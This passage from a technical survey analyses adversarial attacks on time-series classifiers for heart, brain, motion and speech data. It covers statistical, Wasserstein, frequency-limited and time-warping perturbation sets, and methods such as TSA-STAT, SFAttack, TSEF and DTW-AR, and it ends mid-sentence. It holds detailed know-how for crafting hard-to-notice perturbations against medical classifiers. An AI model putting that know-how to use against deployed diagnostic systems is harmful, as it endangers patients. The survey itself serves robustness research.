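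Pialla and colleagues also checked whether the attacked series still belonged to their original classes. On RTD, a collection of digits written in the air, the attack succeeded on 82.9% of the series and the digits remained legible. Most sensor data can't be read by eye like this, so on about twenty other datasets they used a nearest-neighbour classifier with the DTW distance. It mostly gave the attacked series the same labels as before, but on three datasets it put all of them into a single class. They conclude that the true classes had changed on those three datasets, but it is equally possible that the nearest-neighbour classifier failed.

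### Matching the statistics of the series

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, drop the limit on individual readings altogether. Their framework, TSA-STAT, bounds summary statistics S₁, …, Sₘ of each channel:

|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic i and every channel

The final set of statistics was chosen from nine candidates by discarding those that the optimiser couldn't keep close to their original values. It contains the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the distribution of values is) or kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The root mean square adds little, because its square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself, was the only candidate that depends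 on the order of the readings, and it is not in the final set.

TSA-STAT also replaces the added vector with a polynomial:

X′ = a₀ + a₁·X + a₂·X²

The coefficients a₀, a₁ and a₂ are tables of the same shape as X, and multiplication and squaring apply to each reading separately. If the coefficients at one position are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05, a reading of 2 becomes 2.1 and a reading of −2 becomes −1.5, so the same coefficients change different series by different amounts. An ordinary added perturbation is the special case a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.

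Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomials allow more adversarial examples than added perturbations do, but the proof treats the added vector as a constant that can't depend on the input. For a single series X, the two are equally expressive, since any adversarial example X′ equals X plus the difference X′ − X. The polynomial's advantage is in universal attacks, where the attacker computes one set of coefficients in advance and applies it to many series without using the network again. In universal attacks on WISDM, a dataset of phone motion signals, polynomials of degrees 1 and 2 did better than an added constant, and the gains levelled off from degree 3.

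The attacker finds the coefficients by gradient descent on the sum of two losses:

L_label = max( highest score of any other class − score of the target class, ρ )

L_stat = Σᵢ (largest change in Sᵢ across channels)

The scores are the network's outputs before it turns them into probabilities. Belkhouja and Doppa set ρ to −20, so the label loss stops falling once the target class's score leads by 20, and the search can then focus on the statistics. PGD would need to project a series back onto the permitted statistics, and no simple projection exists. The optimisation therefore steers the series towards meeting the bounds but doesn't guarantee that it will, and Belkhouja and Doppa check this only by experiment.

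All the attacks were targeted, which makes success harder. On WISDM and on HAPT, a dataset of human activities and changes of posture, the attacks usually produced the chosen label at least 70% of the time. They did less well on ChlorineConcentration, where they only roughly matched FGSM. Examples made on a convolutional network also fooled two recurrent networks that the attacker had never queried. Against an LSTM, one of the two, success ranged from 5.7% on CharacterTrajectories, a set of pen movements, to 89% on the simulated dataset CylinderBellFunnel. (The paper also derives a certificate for bounded changes in the statistics.)

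A perturbation can preserve a series' statistics while changing its meaning. Reversing the series 0, 1, 2, 3 leaves its mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness and kurtosis unchanged but turns a rise into a fall. SyntheticControl, another of the nine datasets in the TSA-STAT experiments, has separate classes for rising and falling trends, so reversing a rising series gives the attacker a series that truly belongs to the other class without using any of the statistical budget. Shuffling the readings of a heart recording also uses none of this budget, although it leaves no heartbeat.

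The set permits such series, but two results from Belkhouja and Doppa suggest that the search doesn't often find them. In two-dimensional maps of WISDM and HAPT, TSA-STAT's examples lie at least as close to their originals as PGD's do. Adversarial training on TSA-STAT examples also raised one network's accuracy on clean SyntheticControl series from 90% to 97%, whereas training on norm-limited examples generally lowered clean accuracy. If many attacked series had changed class, training with their old labels should have reduced accuracy. These results are indirect evidence about typical examples, but a claim about the worst case has to cover the whole set, including the reversed series.

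### Moving mass along the time axis

The Wasserstein distance does take account of order. It treats each reading as a pile of earth and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one series into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use it to limit attacks on single-channel series, for which a simple formula based on running totals exists:

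W(X, X′) = Σₜ | (X₁ + … + Xₜ) − (X′₁ + … + X′ₜ) |

Moving a spike from the second position to the third turns 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 1, 0. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1, which differ by 1 at a single position, so the transport distance is 1. Moving the spike one step further gives a transport distance of 2, while the ℓ2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. The spike can also be split. If half of it stays in place and the other half moves one step, the transport distance is 0.5, and the new series contains readings of 0.5 that were not in the original.

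The earth-moving interpretation requires non-negative readings and equal totals. A standard way to meet both conditions is to add a constant that makes every reading non-negative and then divide by the sum, so −1, 2, 0, 1 becomes 0, 3/6, 1/6, 2/6. Wang and colleagues describe no such normalisation for their attack, and only the theorem behind the defence they test assumes it. Without it, the formula still gives a number, but that number no longer measures transport. On a series of 96 readings, adding 0.01 to the first reading shifts every running total and gives 0.96, while adding 0.01 to the last reading gives 0.01.

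The formula also assigns smaller distances to jagged changes than to smooth ones. Over 96 readings, an alternating perturbation of ±0.1 has a transport distance of 4.8, because each change cancels the one before it. A single slow sine wave of the same height has a distance of about 147. A transport limit therefore easily allows the jagged pattern that Gaussian averaging removes, so another constraint has to keep that pattern's amplitude low.

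In the attack of Wang and colleagues, an ℓ∞ clip does this. Each round has three steps:

1. Move the series in the direction that raises the loss, as in PGD.
2. Clip every reading to within an ℓ∞ budget of its original value.
3. If the Wasserstein distance is still too large, reduce it by gradient descent until it falls below the limit.

The last step finds a point inside the set, but not necessarily the nearest one. Skipping the clip generally lowered the success rate, and of two examples with equal Wasserstein distances, the clipped one looked more natural.

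Wang and colleagues attacked several networks on three UCR heart datasets. Their highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. On ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, success eventually fell as either budget grew, which is again a sign that the search was failing, so the 62% and 74% are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

The comparison with ordinary PGD has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues matched the two methods by giving PGD an ℓ∞ budget equal to the largest change in any Wasserstein example. The Wasserstein attack still succeeded more often in most settings, but all its examples lay inside the set that PGD was searching, so PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that its budget allowed. The result shows that the Wasserstein search was better guided, but not that its perturbation set is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues support their claim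 that the Wasserstein examples look more natural with three randomly chosen plots, and they report no test with observers.

The scale of the Wasserstein budget is also unclear. The paper's example pairs a distance of 0.01 with a change of 0.2 to a single reading, but by the formula above, changing any reading by 0.2 gives a distance of at least 0.2. The experiments may have used further scaling, such as division by the length of the series, so the reported budgets shouldn't be carried over to other work.

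### Wasserstein smoothing as a defence

The defence that Wang and colleagues tested, Wasserstein smoothing, comes from work by Levine and Feizi on images. It describes a change to the series as a list of flows between neighbouring positions, so that the Wasserstein distance becomes the sum of the absolute flows. The defender adds random noise to the flows, classifies many noisy copies and averages the outputs. If f̄ is the average probability of the correct class and σ sets the amount of noise, no change within a Wasserstein distance ζ can alter the smoothed prediction as long as

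f̄ ≥ e^(2√2·ζ/σ) · (1 − f̄)

With σ = 0.01, a radius of 0.01 requires f̄ to be at least 0.94, and a radius of 0.1 requires it to differ from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. Certified accuracy in the experiments nevertheless stopped falling beyond a radius of 0.1, probably because Wang and colleagues estimated f̄ from 100 noisy copies. If the estimate is exactly 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any radius. But even if all 100 copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that f̄ exceeds 0.97, which certifies a radius of about 0.012.

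Wang and colleagues also applied the defence, with σ = 0.1, to examples that had already fooled the undefended networks. It restored some correct predictions when the Wasserstein distance was small. Beyond a distance of 0.06, the gain was limited and constant. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance. This was a static evaluation, so an adaptive attacker would probably reduce the gain further.

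### What each set permits and forbids

| Perturbation set | What it limits | Changes it permits | Changes it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian averaging (Han and colleagues) | The height of θ before averaging | Slow swells and low humps anywhere, even on a flat baseline | Tall sawtooth patterns, isolated spikes, shifting a sharp peak by one step |
| Jump penalty (Pialla and colleagues) | Total jumps and ℓ2 size, with no fixed budget | Slow swells and a few abrupt steps | Nothing outright, though sawtooth patterns are expensive |
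| Matched statistics (Belkhouja and Doppa) | Mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and skewness or kurtosis | Any reordering of a channel's readings, including reversal | Large offsets, rescaling, a single extreme reading |
| Transport with a clip (Wang and colleagues) | Differences between running totals, plus a clip on each reading | Low sawtooth patterns, small amounts moved a short way in time | Long slow swells, large amounts moved far in time |

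## How are perturbations constrained by frequency?

Any series of T readings is a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the length of the series. Slow waves make up trends and gradual rises and falls, while fast ones make up jitter and sharp edges. A frequency-domain threat model limits how much of each wave the attacker may add, remove or move.

### From readings to waves

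The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns the T readings of a perturbation δ into T complex numbers:

Fₖ = Σₜ δₜ · e^(−2πj·kt/T)

Here j is the square root of −1, and t and k run from 0 to T − 1. Entry k, called a bin, describes the wave that completes k cycles over the series. Its magnitude |Fₖ| gives the size of the wave, and its phase (the angle of the complex number) gives the position of the peaks. When the readings are real numbers, bin T − k has the same magnitude as bin k and the opposite phase, so most waves appear in two bins. If a sensor takes f readings a second, bin k corresponds to a frequency of k·f/T hertz (Hz), and the highest frequency the series can represent is f/2.

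Parseval's identity connects the two descriptions:

Σₜ δₜ² = (1/T) · Σₖ |Fₖ|²

An ℓ2 budget therefore caps the total energy, meaning the sum of squares, but leaves the attacker free to spend it on any wave.

A sine wave of height 0.1 that completes one cycle over a series of 100 readings has squared values that sum to 0.5, so its ℓ2 size is 0.707. Its spectrum has a magnitude of 5 in bins 1 and 99 and zero elsewhere, which gives the same sum of squares, (25 + 25)/100 = 0.5. A perturbation of the kind FGSM produces, +0.1 or −0.1 at every reading, has an ℓ2 size of 1.0, and how often the sign flips affects which frequencies hold its energy. If the sign flips at every step, all the energy is in bin 50, with a magnitude of 10. If the first 50 readings rise by 0.1 and the last 50 fall by 0.1, about 81% of the energy is in bins 1 and 99, and the sharp edges account for the rest. All three perturbations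 fit the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

### Four kinds of frequency limit

The simplest constraint limits the perturbation to certain frequency bands. The attacker sets every forbidden bin of the perturbation to zero and transforms back. By Parseval's identity, the result is the nearest permitted perturbation in ℓ2, so PGD can use this step as its projection. To meet an ℓ2 budget as well, the attacker can scale the whole perturbation down, which leaves the zeros in place. Clipping to meet an ℓ∞ budget can violate the band limit, because clipping a sine wave adds components at odd multiples of its frequency. The attacker can instead scale the whole perturbation down until its largest change fits the budget. Two attacks on heart recordings use band limits because the equipment filters the signal before classifying it. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) keeps the perturbation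 inside the band that the filter passes. *ECGadv* restricts the perturbation's power in the bands that the filter removes.

A finer limit gives each bin its own budget, |Fₖ| ≤ bₖ. If T = 100 and the budget is 5 in bins 1 to 4 and their mirrors, and zero elsewhere, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm can reach √(8 × 25/100) = 1.41. A single reading can change by almost 0.4 if the peaks of the four waves nearly coincide, so a small budget for each bin doesn't guarantee a small change to each reading.

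The attacker can also multiply the signal's spectrum by a filter instead of adding a perturbation. Bin k of the attacked series is then mₖ times bin k of the original, where mₖ might lie between 0 (remove the wave) and 2 (double it). The filter can't introduce a wave that the signal lacks, and it leaves the phases unchanged. It needs a separate size limit, since setting every mₖ to zero erases the series.

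A phase-only change keeps every magnitude and rotates the phases, with opposite rotations in mirrored bins. This preserves the energy of the series but can change its shape. For example, a spike of height 1 in 100 readings has a magnitude of 1 in every bin, and random phases turn it into noise with a typical reading of 0.1. Playing a series backwards also changes only the phases, so a phase-only constraint, like the matched statistics of TSA-STAT, allows a rising trend to become a falling one. A time shift is the special case in which the rotation grows in proportion to the frequency index k.

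Each of these limits defines a perturbation set only if the attacker enforces it. Many attacks instead add a frequency term to the loss, which guides the search but doesn't restrict the set. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks forecasting networks by penalising differences between the spectra of the original and attacked inputs, and between the spectra of the forecast and the attacker's target. It then clips the attacked input to within 0.25 of the original. The frequency term improved the attack slightly. On one set of electricity-transformer data, the mean error between the forecast and the attacker's target fell from 0.210 to 0.198. But the perturbation set is still the ordinary pointwise one, and a network that withstands Fre-CW has been tested against only one method of searching that set.

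### Matching the signal's spectrum

Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, wanted a single perturbation that an attacker could play on a loop near a microphone or sensor. They asked that no bin of the attacked signal exceed twice its original magnitude:

|Fₖ(X + δ)| ≤ 2 · |Fₖ(X)|

The attacker may not add energy at frequencies where the signal has none. At other frequencies the limit is loose, since even flipping the sign of the whole signal leaves every magnitude unchanged. Coda and colleagues enforce the limit through a penalty, so the final perturbation may exceed it at some frequencies. At each training pass, they also shift the perturbation in time by a random amount, by rotating its phases, so that it works wherever in the loop the recording begins.

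They tested the attack on one-second spoken words and on voltage recordings that identify household devices. To see whether a filter would remove the perturbations, they trained new classifiers on low-pass filtered data, which keeps only the slower waves, and tested them on the existing perturbations. On the spoken words, the attack still succeeded at least 32% of the time at every cutoff. The success rates of FGSM, an older universal attack and a version of their own attack without the frequency penalty all fell from 40% to below 20% once the filter removed everything above 500 Hz. This static evaluation shows that filtering removes FGSM examples made without regard to the filter, but it doesn't show that filtering stops an attacker who computes the gradient through the filter.

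The perturbations were also large. Many tests used a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, at which the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power and about 32% of its ℓ2 norm. By comparison, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a z-normalised series limits the perturbation to 10% of the series' ℓ2 norm. Keeping the perturbation close to the signal's spectrum also seems to weaken the attack. At 5 decibels, where the perturbation is larger still, the attack changed 50.5% of the correct outputs of a separate speech-to-text system, while random noise changed 48.3%. A version trained with only the looser of the two frequency penalties changed 73.6%.

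### SFAttack: removing the slow waves

Where Coda and colleagues kept to the frequencies already in the signal, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, removed the lowest ones. Their premise is that people notice a slow change, such as a shift in level, more readily than a fast ripple. SFAttack works as follows:

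1. For each class, find a shapelet, a segment whose presence best separates the classes. The search measures how closely each training series matches a candidate segment anywhere along its length, then splits the series into close and distant matches. The best segment leaves the classes least mixed. With five series in each of two classes, a perfect split gains one bit of information and a useless one gains nothing.
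2. Find the series of another class most similar to the one under attack, and aim for that class.
3. Compute the gradient and divide it into the part inside the shapelet's interval and the part outside. Scale each part to an ℓ2 size of 1, then multiply the outside part by 0.1.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines. Set the lowest quarter of the coefficients to zero, transform back and restore the previous ℓ2 size.
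5. Add a small multiple of the result to the series, and repeat for ten rounds.

The frequency limit is a true constraint because every step stays in the permitted band, and so does the sum of the steps. The cutoff excludes waves with a period longer than eight time steps. The restriction in time is much looser than the word "shapelet" suggests, because the experiments set the shapelet length to half of the series.

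Gu and colleagues attacked three classifiers on UCR datasets of heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds. Averaged over the nine classifier-dataset pairs, SFAttack succeeded on 83.1% of series and PGD on 81.3%. They report that SFAttack's perturbations were about 17.4% smaller in ℓ2 norm at comparable success. The average reduction is nearly the same when SFAttack is compared, for each pair, with whichever of the six rival attacks made the smallest changes. Individual reductions range from 6% to 23%.

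The reported perturbation sizes and low-frequency scores are hard to interpret as absolute values, so they are more useful for comparing attacks. With the stated budget of 0.25, FGSM on a gesture series of 945 readings could produce an ℓ2 size of at most 7.7, but the reported sizes are 18.6 to 22.7. A perturbation with no energy below the cutoff should have a low-frequency score of zero, but SFAttack's scores range from 0.62 to 3.09, roughly half those of the other attacks. The score may use a higher cutoff than the attack does, or the implementation may reintroduce some low frequencies.

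In an ablation on the heartbeat data with InceptionTime, removing the frequency step barely changed the success rate (82.5% instead of 82.6%), but it raised the perturbation's ℓ2 size from 13.25 to 14.67 and its low-frequency score from 2.41 to 5.39. Replacing the shapelets with random segments raised the ℓ2 size more, to 15.28. The attack evidently didn't need low-frequency perturbations to succeed, and the choice of segment reduced the perturbation's size at least as much as the frequency step did.

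### TSEF: filtering part of the signal

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TSEF. It must make the classifier output a chosen label and also control the output of an explainer, a program that highlights the readings responsible for a prediction. The highlighted region should stay where an auditor would expect it for the original class.

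TSEF first learns a time mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each reading. It suppresses the masked readings and looks for the region whose removal does most to produce the desired label and explanation. Penalties favor a sparse mask made of continuous stretches. TSEF then cuts out the masked part of the signal, transforms it to the frequency domain, multiplies each bin by a learned factor between 0 and 2, transforms it back and adds the result to the rest of the series.

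A small change to a few frequency bins can produce a large spike after the inverse transform, so TSEF rescales the filter's effect. If the unscaled filter would change a reading by at most 2.0 and the budget is 0.5, TSEF multiplies the effect by 0.98 × 0.5/2.0 = 0.245, which reduces the largest change to 0.49. The budget is a tenth of each series' range, so for a z-normalised series that runs from −2 to 3 it is 0.5, five times the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that Kroll used.

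The ℓ∞ budget and the range of the filter are hard limits, while the sparsity of the mask is only a preference. A filter can't introduce new frequencies, but cutting out a segment weakens this restriction because the edges of the cut contain many frequencies absent from the full signal, which the filter can amplify.

All attacks in the experiments targeted a transformer, a network that weighs every time step against every other. An attack counted as successful only if the transformer output a particular, randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the success rates with TIMEX++ as the explainer.

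| Dataset | PGD | SFAttack | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (simulated) | 84.6% | 78.1% | 84.8% |
| SeqComb-UV (simulated) | 50.2% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| SeqComb-MV (simulated) | 74.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| ECG | 94.6% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| PAM (physical activity) | 59.7% | not run | 61.4% |
| Epilepsy | 19.1% | not run | 19.9% |

Most differences between the success rates of PGD and TSEF are within the reported uncertainty of one to four percentage points, except on the two SeqComb datasets. PGD could search the whole ℓ∞ set, so its lower rates there show that it missed examples within its budget. TSEF has a clearer advantage in its explanations, which came much closer to the intended region at similar success rates. SFAttack did worse than PGD on the three simulated datasets, although Gu and colleagues had found it about as successful. An ℓ∞ budget probably puts SFAttack at a disadvantage,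 because it concentrates its changes in part of the series and can't make larger changes there to compensate.

The filter alone was a weak attack on SeqComb-MV. Applied to the entire series, it succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the time mask with ordinary PGD steps and 78.9% for the full method. When the filter covers the whole series, one large spike makes TSEF shrink the change everywhere, which may explain why localising the filter helped so much.

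### Penalising the slow waves

SFAttack tested a high-frequency limit on three datasets. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a softer constraint, a penalty on low frequencies, on all 128 UCR datasets. It started from SWAP, an attack that tries to exchange the probabilities of the top two classes and leave the others unchanged. It then added a term to SWAP's loss that penalises the perturbation's frequency components, with the most weight on low frequencies. The attack can still use low frequencies, but doing so increases its loss.

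The table compares this with plain SWAP and with a version that penalises ℓ2 size directly. Each cell gives the average success rate and the mean ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Network | SWAP | With ℓ2 penalty | With frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.6%, 1.06 | 73.5%, 0.94 | 73.8%, 0.74 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6%, 1.15 | 72.3%, 0.98 | 72.9%, 0.65 |
| MACNN | 58.0%, 0.83 | 40.2%, 0.26 | 59.4%, 0.49 |
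| ResNet18 | 90.7%, 0.50 | 90.6%, 0.43 | 90.8%, 0.32 |
| TS2V | 65.1%, 1.36 | 44.1%, 0.54 | 65.3%, 0.86 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the frequency penalty markedly improves the attack. Success hardly changed, but the perturbations were 30% to 44% smaller than with plain SWAP. Part of this reduction could come from the form of the penalty, since shrinking any perturbation also shrinks its slow waves. Comparison with the ℓ2 penalty partly tests this explanation. On InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and ResNet18, where all versions succeeded about equally often, the frequency penalty still gave perturbations 21% to 34% smaller than the ℓ2 penalty did. A stronger ℓ2 penalty might have narrowed the gap, though on the other two networks it was already strong enough to make many attacks fail.

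The reduction in the SWAP comparison is larger than SFAttack's 17.4%, but SFAttack's figure comes from comparing it with several complete attacks on three datasets, so it also includes the effects of the shapelets and the loss. The SWAP comparison changes only the penalty, which makes it better evidence that these networks respond to fast waves. SFAttack is more informative about an attacker when a hard limit prevents the use of slow waves.

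The difference between a penalty and a limit also matters when the defender smooths the input. Gaussian smoothing removes mostly high frequencies, and strong enough smoothing would remove most of a perturbation confined to them. Li and colleagues ran their attacks through the smoothing layer, so the search could adapt to it. With the frequency penalty, smoothing reduced the attack's success rate only from 73.8% to 69.8% on InceptionTime and from 90.8% to 81.0% on ResNet18. Adding white noise instead of smoothing reduced the rates to 66.7% and 76.3%.

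### Which bands do the most damage?

In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, Tiwari attacked networks that classify abnormal heartbeats and detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings (EEG). The experiments included FGSM, PGD, perturbations limited to chosen Fourier bands, and learned spectral masks. Perturbations at 0–5 Hz reduced accuracy most steeply for both kinds of recording. The learned masks and the networks' gradients pointed to similar frequencies.

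Protecting the 5–20 Hz band, which contains most of the sharp spike in each heartbeat, also made the heart networks significantly more robust. If protection means that the attacker cannot alter this band, robust accuracy can only rise because the perturbation set shrinks, but the size of the rise indicates that these networks depend on more than the slowest waves. The EEG networks remained highly sensitive to slow waves even under strict spectral limits.

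A ranking of frequency bands depends on how the attacker divides the budget. Suppose a series of 100 readings has a slow wave of Fourier magnitude 50 and a fast one of magnitude 5, each with its mirror coefficient. A filter that doubles the slow wave changes the series by 7.07 in ℓ2 norm, while one that doubles the fast wave changes it by 0.707. Heart and brain recordings have much of their energy at low frequencies, so limits proportional to the signal would favour the slow bands even if the network were equally sensitive to all of them. Giving every band the same ℓ2 budget removes that advantage.

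The frequencies an attack perturbs also depend on the network's architecture. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019), perturbations against EEGNet had most of their energy at 3–5 Hz, in the first 0.8 seconds of the recording, while those against a shallower convolutional network spread almost evenly over time and frequency. For networks that estimate a continuous quantity from EEG, *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) found the energy at 3–10 Hz. These results show where the energy fell under a pointwise or ℓ2 criterion, which isn't quite the same as testing each band separately.

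The parts of the spectrum a network uses can also depend on the task. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra (2026) altered the spectra of recordings while preserving their phases. The networks' reliance on the broad background spectrum, as distinct from regular rhythms, varied with the task. A claim that "low frequencies are the vulnerable ones" is therefore incomplete without the network, the task and the budget.

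### Damage and visibility are separate measurements

SFAttack forbids the waves that Tiwari found most damaging. Its cutoff, a period of eight time steps, corresponds to 45 Hz at 360 readings a second and lies above 5 Hz for any sensor that takes more than 40 readings a second. SFAttack's success rate shows that an attack can work without the most damaging band, because it only has to change the prediction and need not do so with the smallest possible perturbation.

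Suppose a network changes its prediction after a slow (low-frequency) perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.25 or a fast (high-frequency) one of size 0.5, so that slow perturbations are twice as damaging per unit. If an observer notices slow changes above 0.2 and fast ones above 0.6, only the fast attack goes unnoticed. If the thresholds are swapped, only the slow attack does. Accuracy measurements can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure what the observer notices.

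Gu and colleagues claim that fast ripples are harder to see, but they rely on image research and plots, and measure stealth by distances rather than with human observers. In Han and colleagues' study of heart recordings, clinicians spotted jagged examples far more often than smooth ones, which suggests the opposite, although smoothing can also reduce the height of a perturbation. A ripple could still go unnoticed in a trace that is already noisy.

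*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) describes an attack on a device that lets people spell by looking at characters that each flicker at a different frequency. Adding a faint 13 Hz wave to the brain recording (EEG) of a person looking at an 8 Hz character changed the character the device selected. The altered recording looked almost identical to the original, and the added wave became visible only when the researchers magnified the difference tenfold.

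Slow perturbations may therefore be both the most damaging and the hardest to notice in heart recordings, contrary to SFAttack's premise. But some of the damage at 0–5 Hz may not be due to network errors. Like the smooth perturbations, a slow hump may change the correct diagnosis, in which case the new label could be right. Separating these possibilities would require attacks confined to one band at a time, with equal ℓ2 sizes, and clinicians to judge whether they can see the change and whether the diagnosis still holds.

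## How do attacks that warp time work?

Delaying a time series by one step can change its values by more than a pointwise budget allows. An attacker who wants to exploit timing therefore needs a perturbation set that measures shifts in time separately from changes in value.

### Why timing matters to a classifier

*Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) distinguishes shifts, which start the series earlier or later, from uniform scaling, which stretches the whole series by one factor, and local warping, which speeds up some parts and slows down others. A convolutional network should cope well with shifts, because its sliding filters respond to a shape wherever it occurs. But many networks also keep only one in every two or four values of their internal signals, and a shift changes which values are kept.

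Even unoptimised time shifts can change a classifier's output. In *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a sound classifier's prediction stayed the same only 82.0% of the time under the smallest time shift. Redesigning the downsampling layers raised this to 92.5%. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) also found that small time shifts visibly reduced performance, although shifts along the frequency axis had a clearer effect. An attacker can also search for the most damaging change of timing.

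### Two threat models with one name

"Time-warping attack" can mean either of two things. In a pure time warp, the attacker only decides when each value occurs:

X′(t) = X(τ(t)), with τ(1) = 1, τ(T) = T and |τ(t) − t| ≤ w

The new series takes its value at time t from position τ(t) in the original series. The function τ never decreases, so events can't swap order. If τ(t) falls between two time steps, the attacker interpolates between their values. The budget w is the maximum number of time steps each value can move. At 100 readings a second, a budget of 5 allows a shift of up to 50 milliseconds.

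In a dynamic time warping (DTW) ball, the attacker may submit any series whose DTW distance from the original is at most ε. The attacker can move readings in time and change their values by a limited amount. ε is in the units of the readings.

To compute the DTW distance between X and Z, fill a table C with one row for each reading of X and one column for each reading of Z:

Cᵢ,ⱼ = (Xᵢ − Zⱼ)² + min( Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ , Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ , Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ )

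Each cell holds the smallest total for aligning the first i readings of X with the first j readings of Z. The three terms in the minimum correspond to advancing in X only, in Z only, or in both. The DTW distance is the square root of the last cell of C, where i = j = T. Following the smallest term back at each step from that cell gives the optimal alignment path.

Moving the pulse X = 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 one step later gives Z = 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The readings of X label the rows below, and those of Z label the columns. Bold cells mark an optimal path.

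| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | **0** |

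For example, the cell in the fourth row and sixth column compares a 2 with a 1, which adds 1 to the smallest neighbouring total, 0, so the cell holds 1. The last cell holds 0, so the DTW distance is 0. The diagonal path, which matches each step with the same step in the other series, has a total of 4, so the ℓ2 distance is the square root of 4, or 2.

The pulse can shift while the DTW distance stays at 0 because the series has spare zeros at both ends. In general, two series have a DTW distance of 0 only if they list the same values in the same order once consecutive repeats are merged. If no two neighbouring readings in a noisy recording are equal, warping it into a different series of the same length always gives a distance above 0. For example, if a sine wave with amplitude 1 and a period of 50 steps is delayed by one step, the DTW distance over 100 readings is 0.18, all of it from the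 two ends, compared with an ℓ2 distance of 0.89.

A pure warp can also move a series outside a small DTW ball. Suppose a series of eight readings is zero except for a spike of height 1 at the third. A warp that moves no value by more than one step can read positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, which skips the spike and returns a flat line. The DTW distance between the two series is 1, because the spike must be matched to a zero. Conversely, a DTW ball contains series with values that the original never took. Robustness to a pure warp of size w and robustness to a DTW ball of size ε are therefore separate claims.

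### The warping band

The DTW recursion doesn't limit how far a value may move in time. If a one-step spike (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes a plateau (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the DTW distance is still 0. The path matches the spike's single 1 with all six 1s in the plateau, then matches the spike's remaining zeros with the plateau's final 0. In a heart recording or machine-monitoring data, a brief spike and a sustained rise could mean quite different things.

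A warping band prevents this by restricting the path to cells with |i − j| ≤ w. With a band of 1, the spike can match at most two of the 1s in the plateau, so the other four each add 1 to the sum of squared differences and the distance rises to 2. The pulse in the table can still move without adding any distance, because its path stays within one cell of the diagonal. With a band of 0, only the diagonal remains and DTW becomes the ℓ2 distance. A DTW threat model therefore has two budgets, w for movement and ε for the residual, and a paper that reports only ε leaves movement unlimited.

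For series with several channels, dynamic time warping usually aligns all channels along one path, so they move together. It can also align each channel separately and add up the distances, which allows an attacker to delay one sensor relative to another. Belkhouja and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well with either version.

### DTW-AR: choosing the path first

Belkhouja and colleagues built the DTW-AR framework around the DTW distance. The attacker knows the network, picks a target class, and uses gradient descent to lower the sum of two losses. The classification loss, L_label, is the one used in TSA-STAT, with ρ set to −5 instead of −20. Once the target class leads by 5, this loss contributes no gradient, and the remaining steps only lower the second loss, which keeps the altered series close to the original.

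The obvious choice for the second loss is the DTW distance itself. It has a gradient wherever a single path is optimal, but the attacker would have to find that path again after every update. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum in the recursion with a smooth approximation, which removes the jumps between paths, but the attacker must still compute the whole DTW table for each update. For Heartbeat, a dataset of heart sounds with 405 time steps, the table has 164,025 cells, and an attack may take thousands of updates.

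Belkhouja and colleagues also object that this approach finds only one adversarial example for each series. The search starts at X itself, where the optimal path is the diagonal, so its first steps resemble those of an ordinary ℓ2 attack. Random starting points might produce more variety, but they don't test this. Their solution is to choose an alignment path P at random before the search begins and keep it fixed. The cost along that path is

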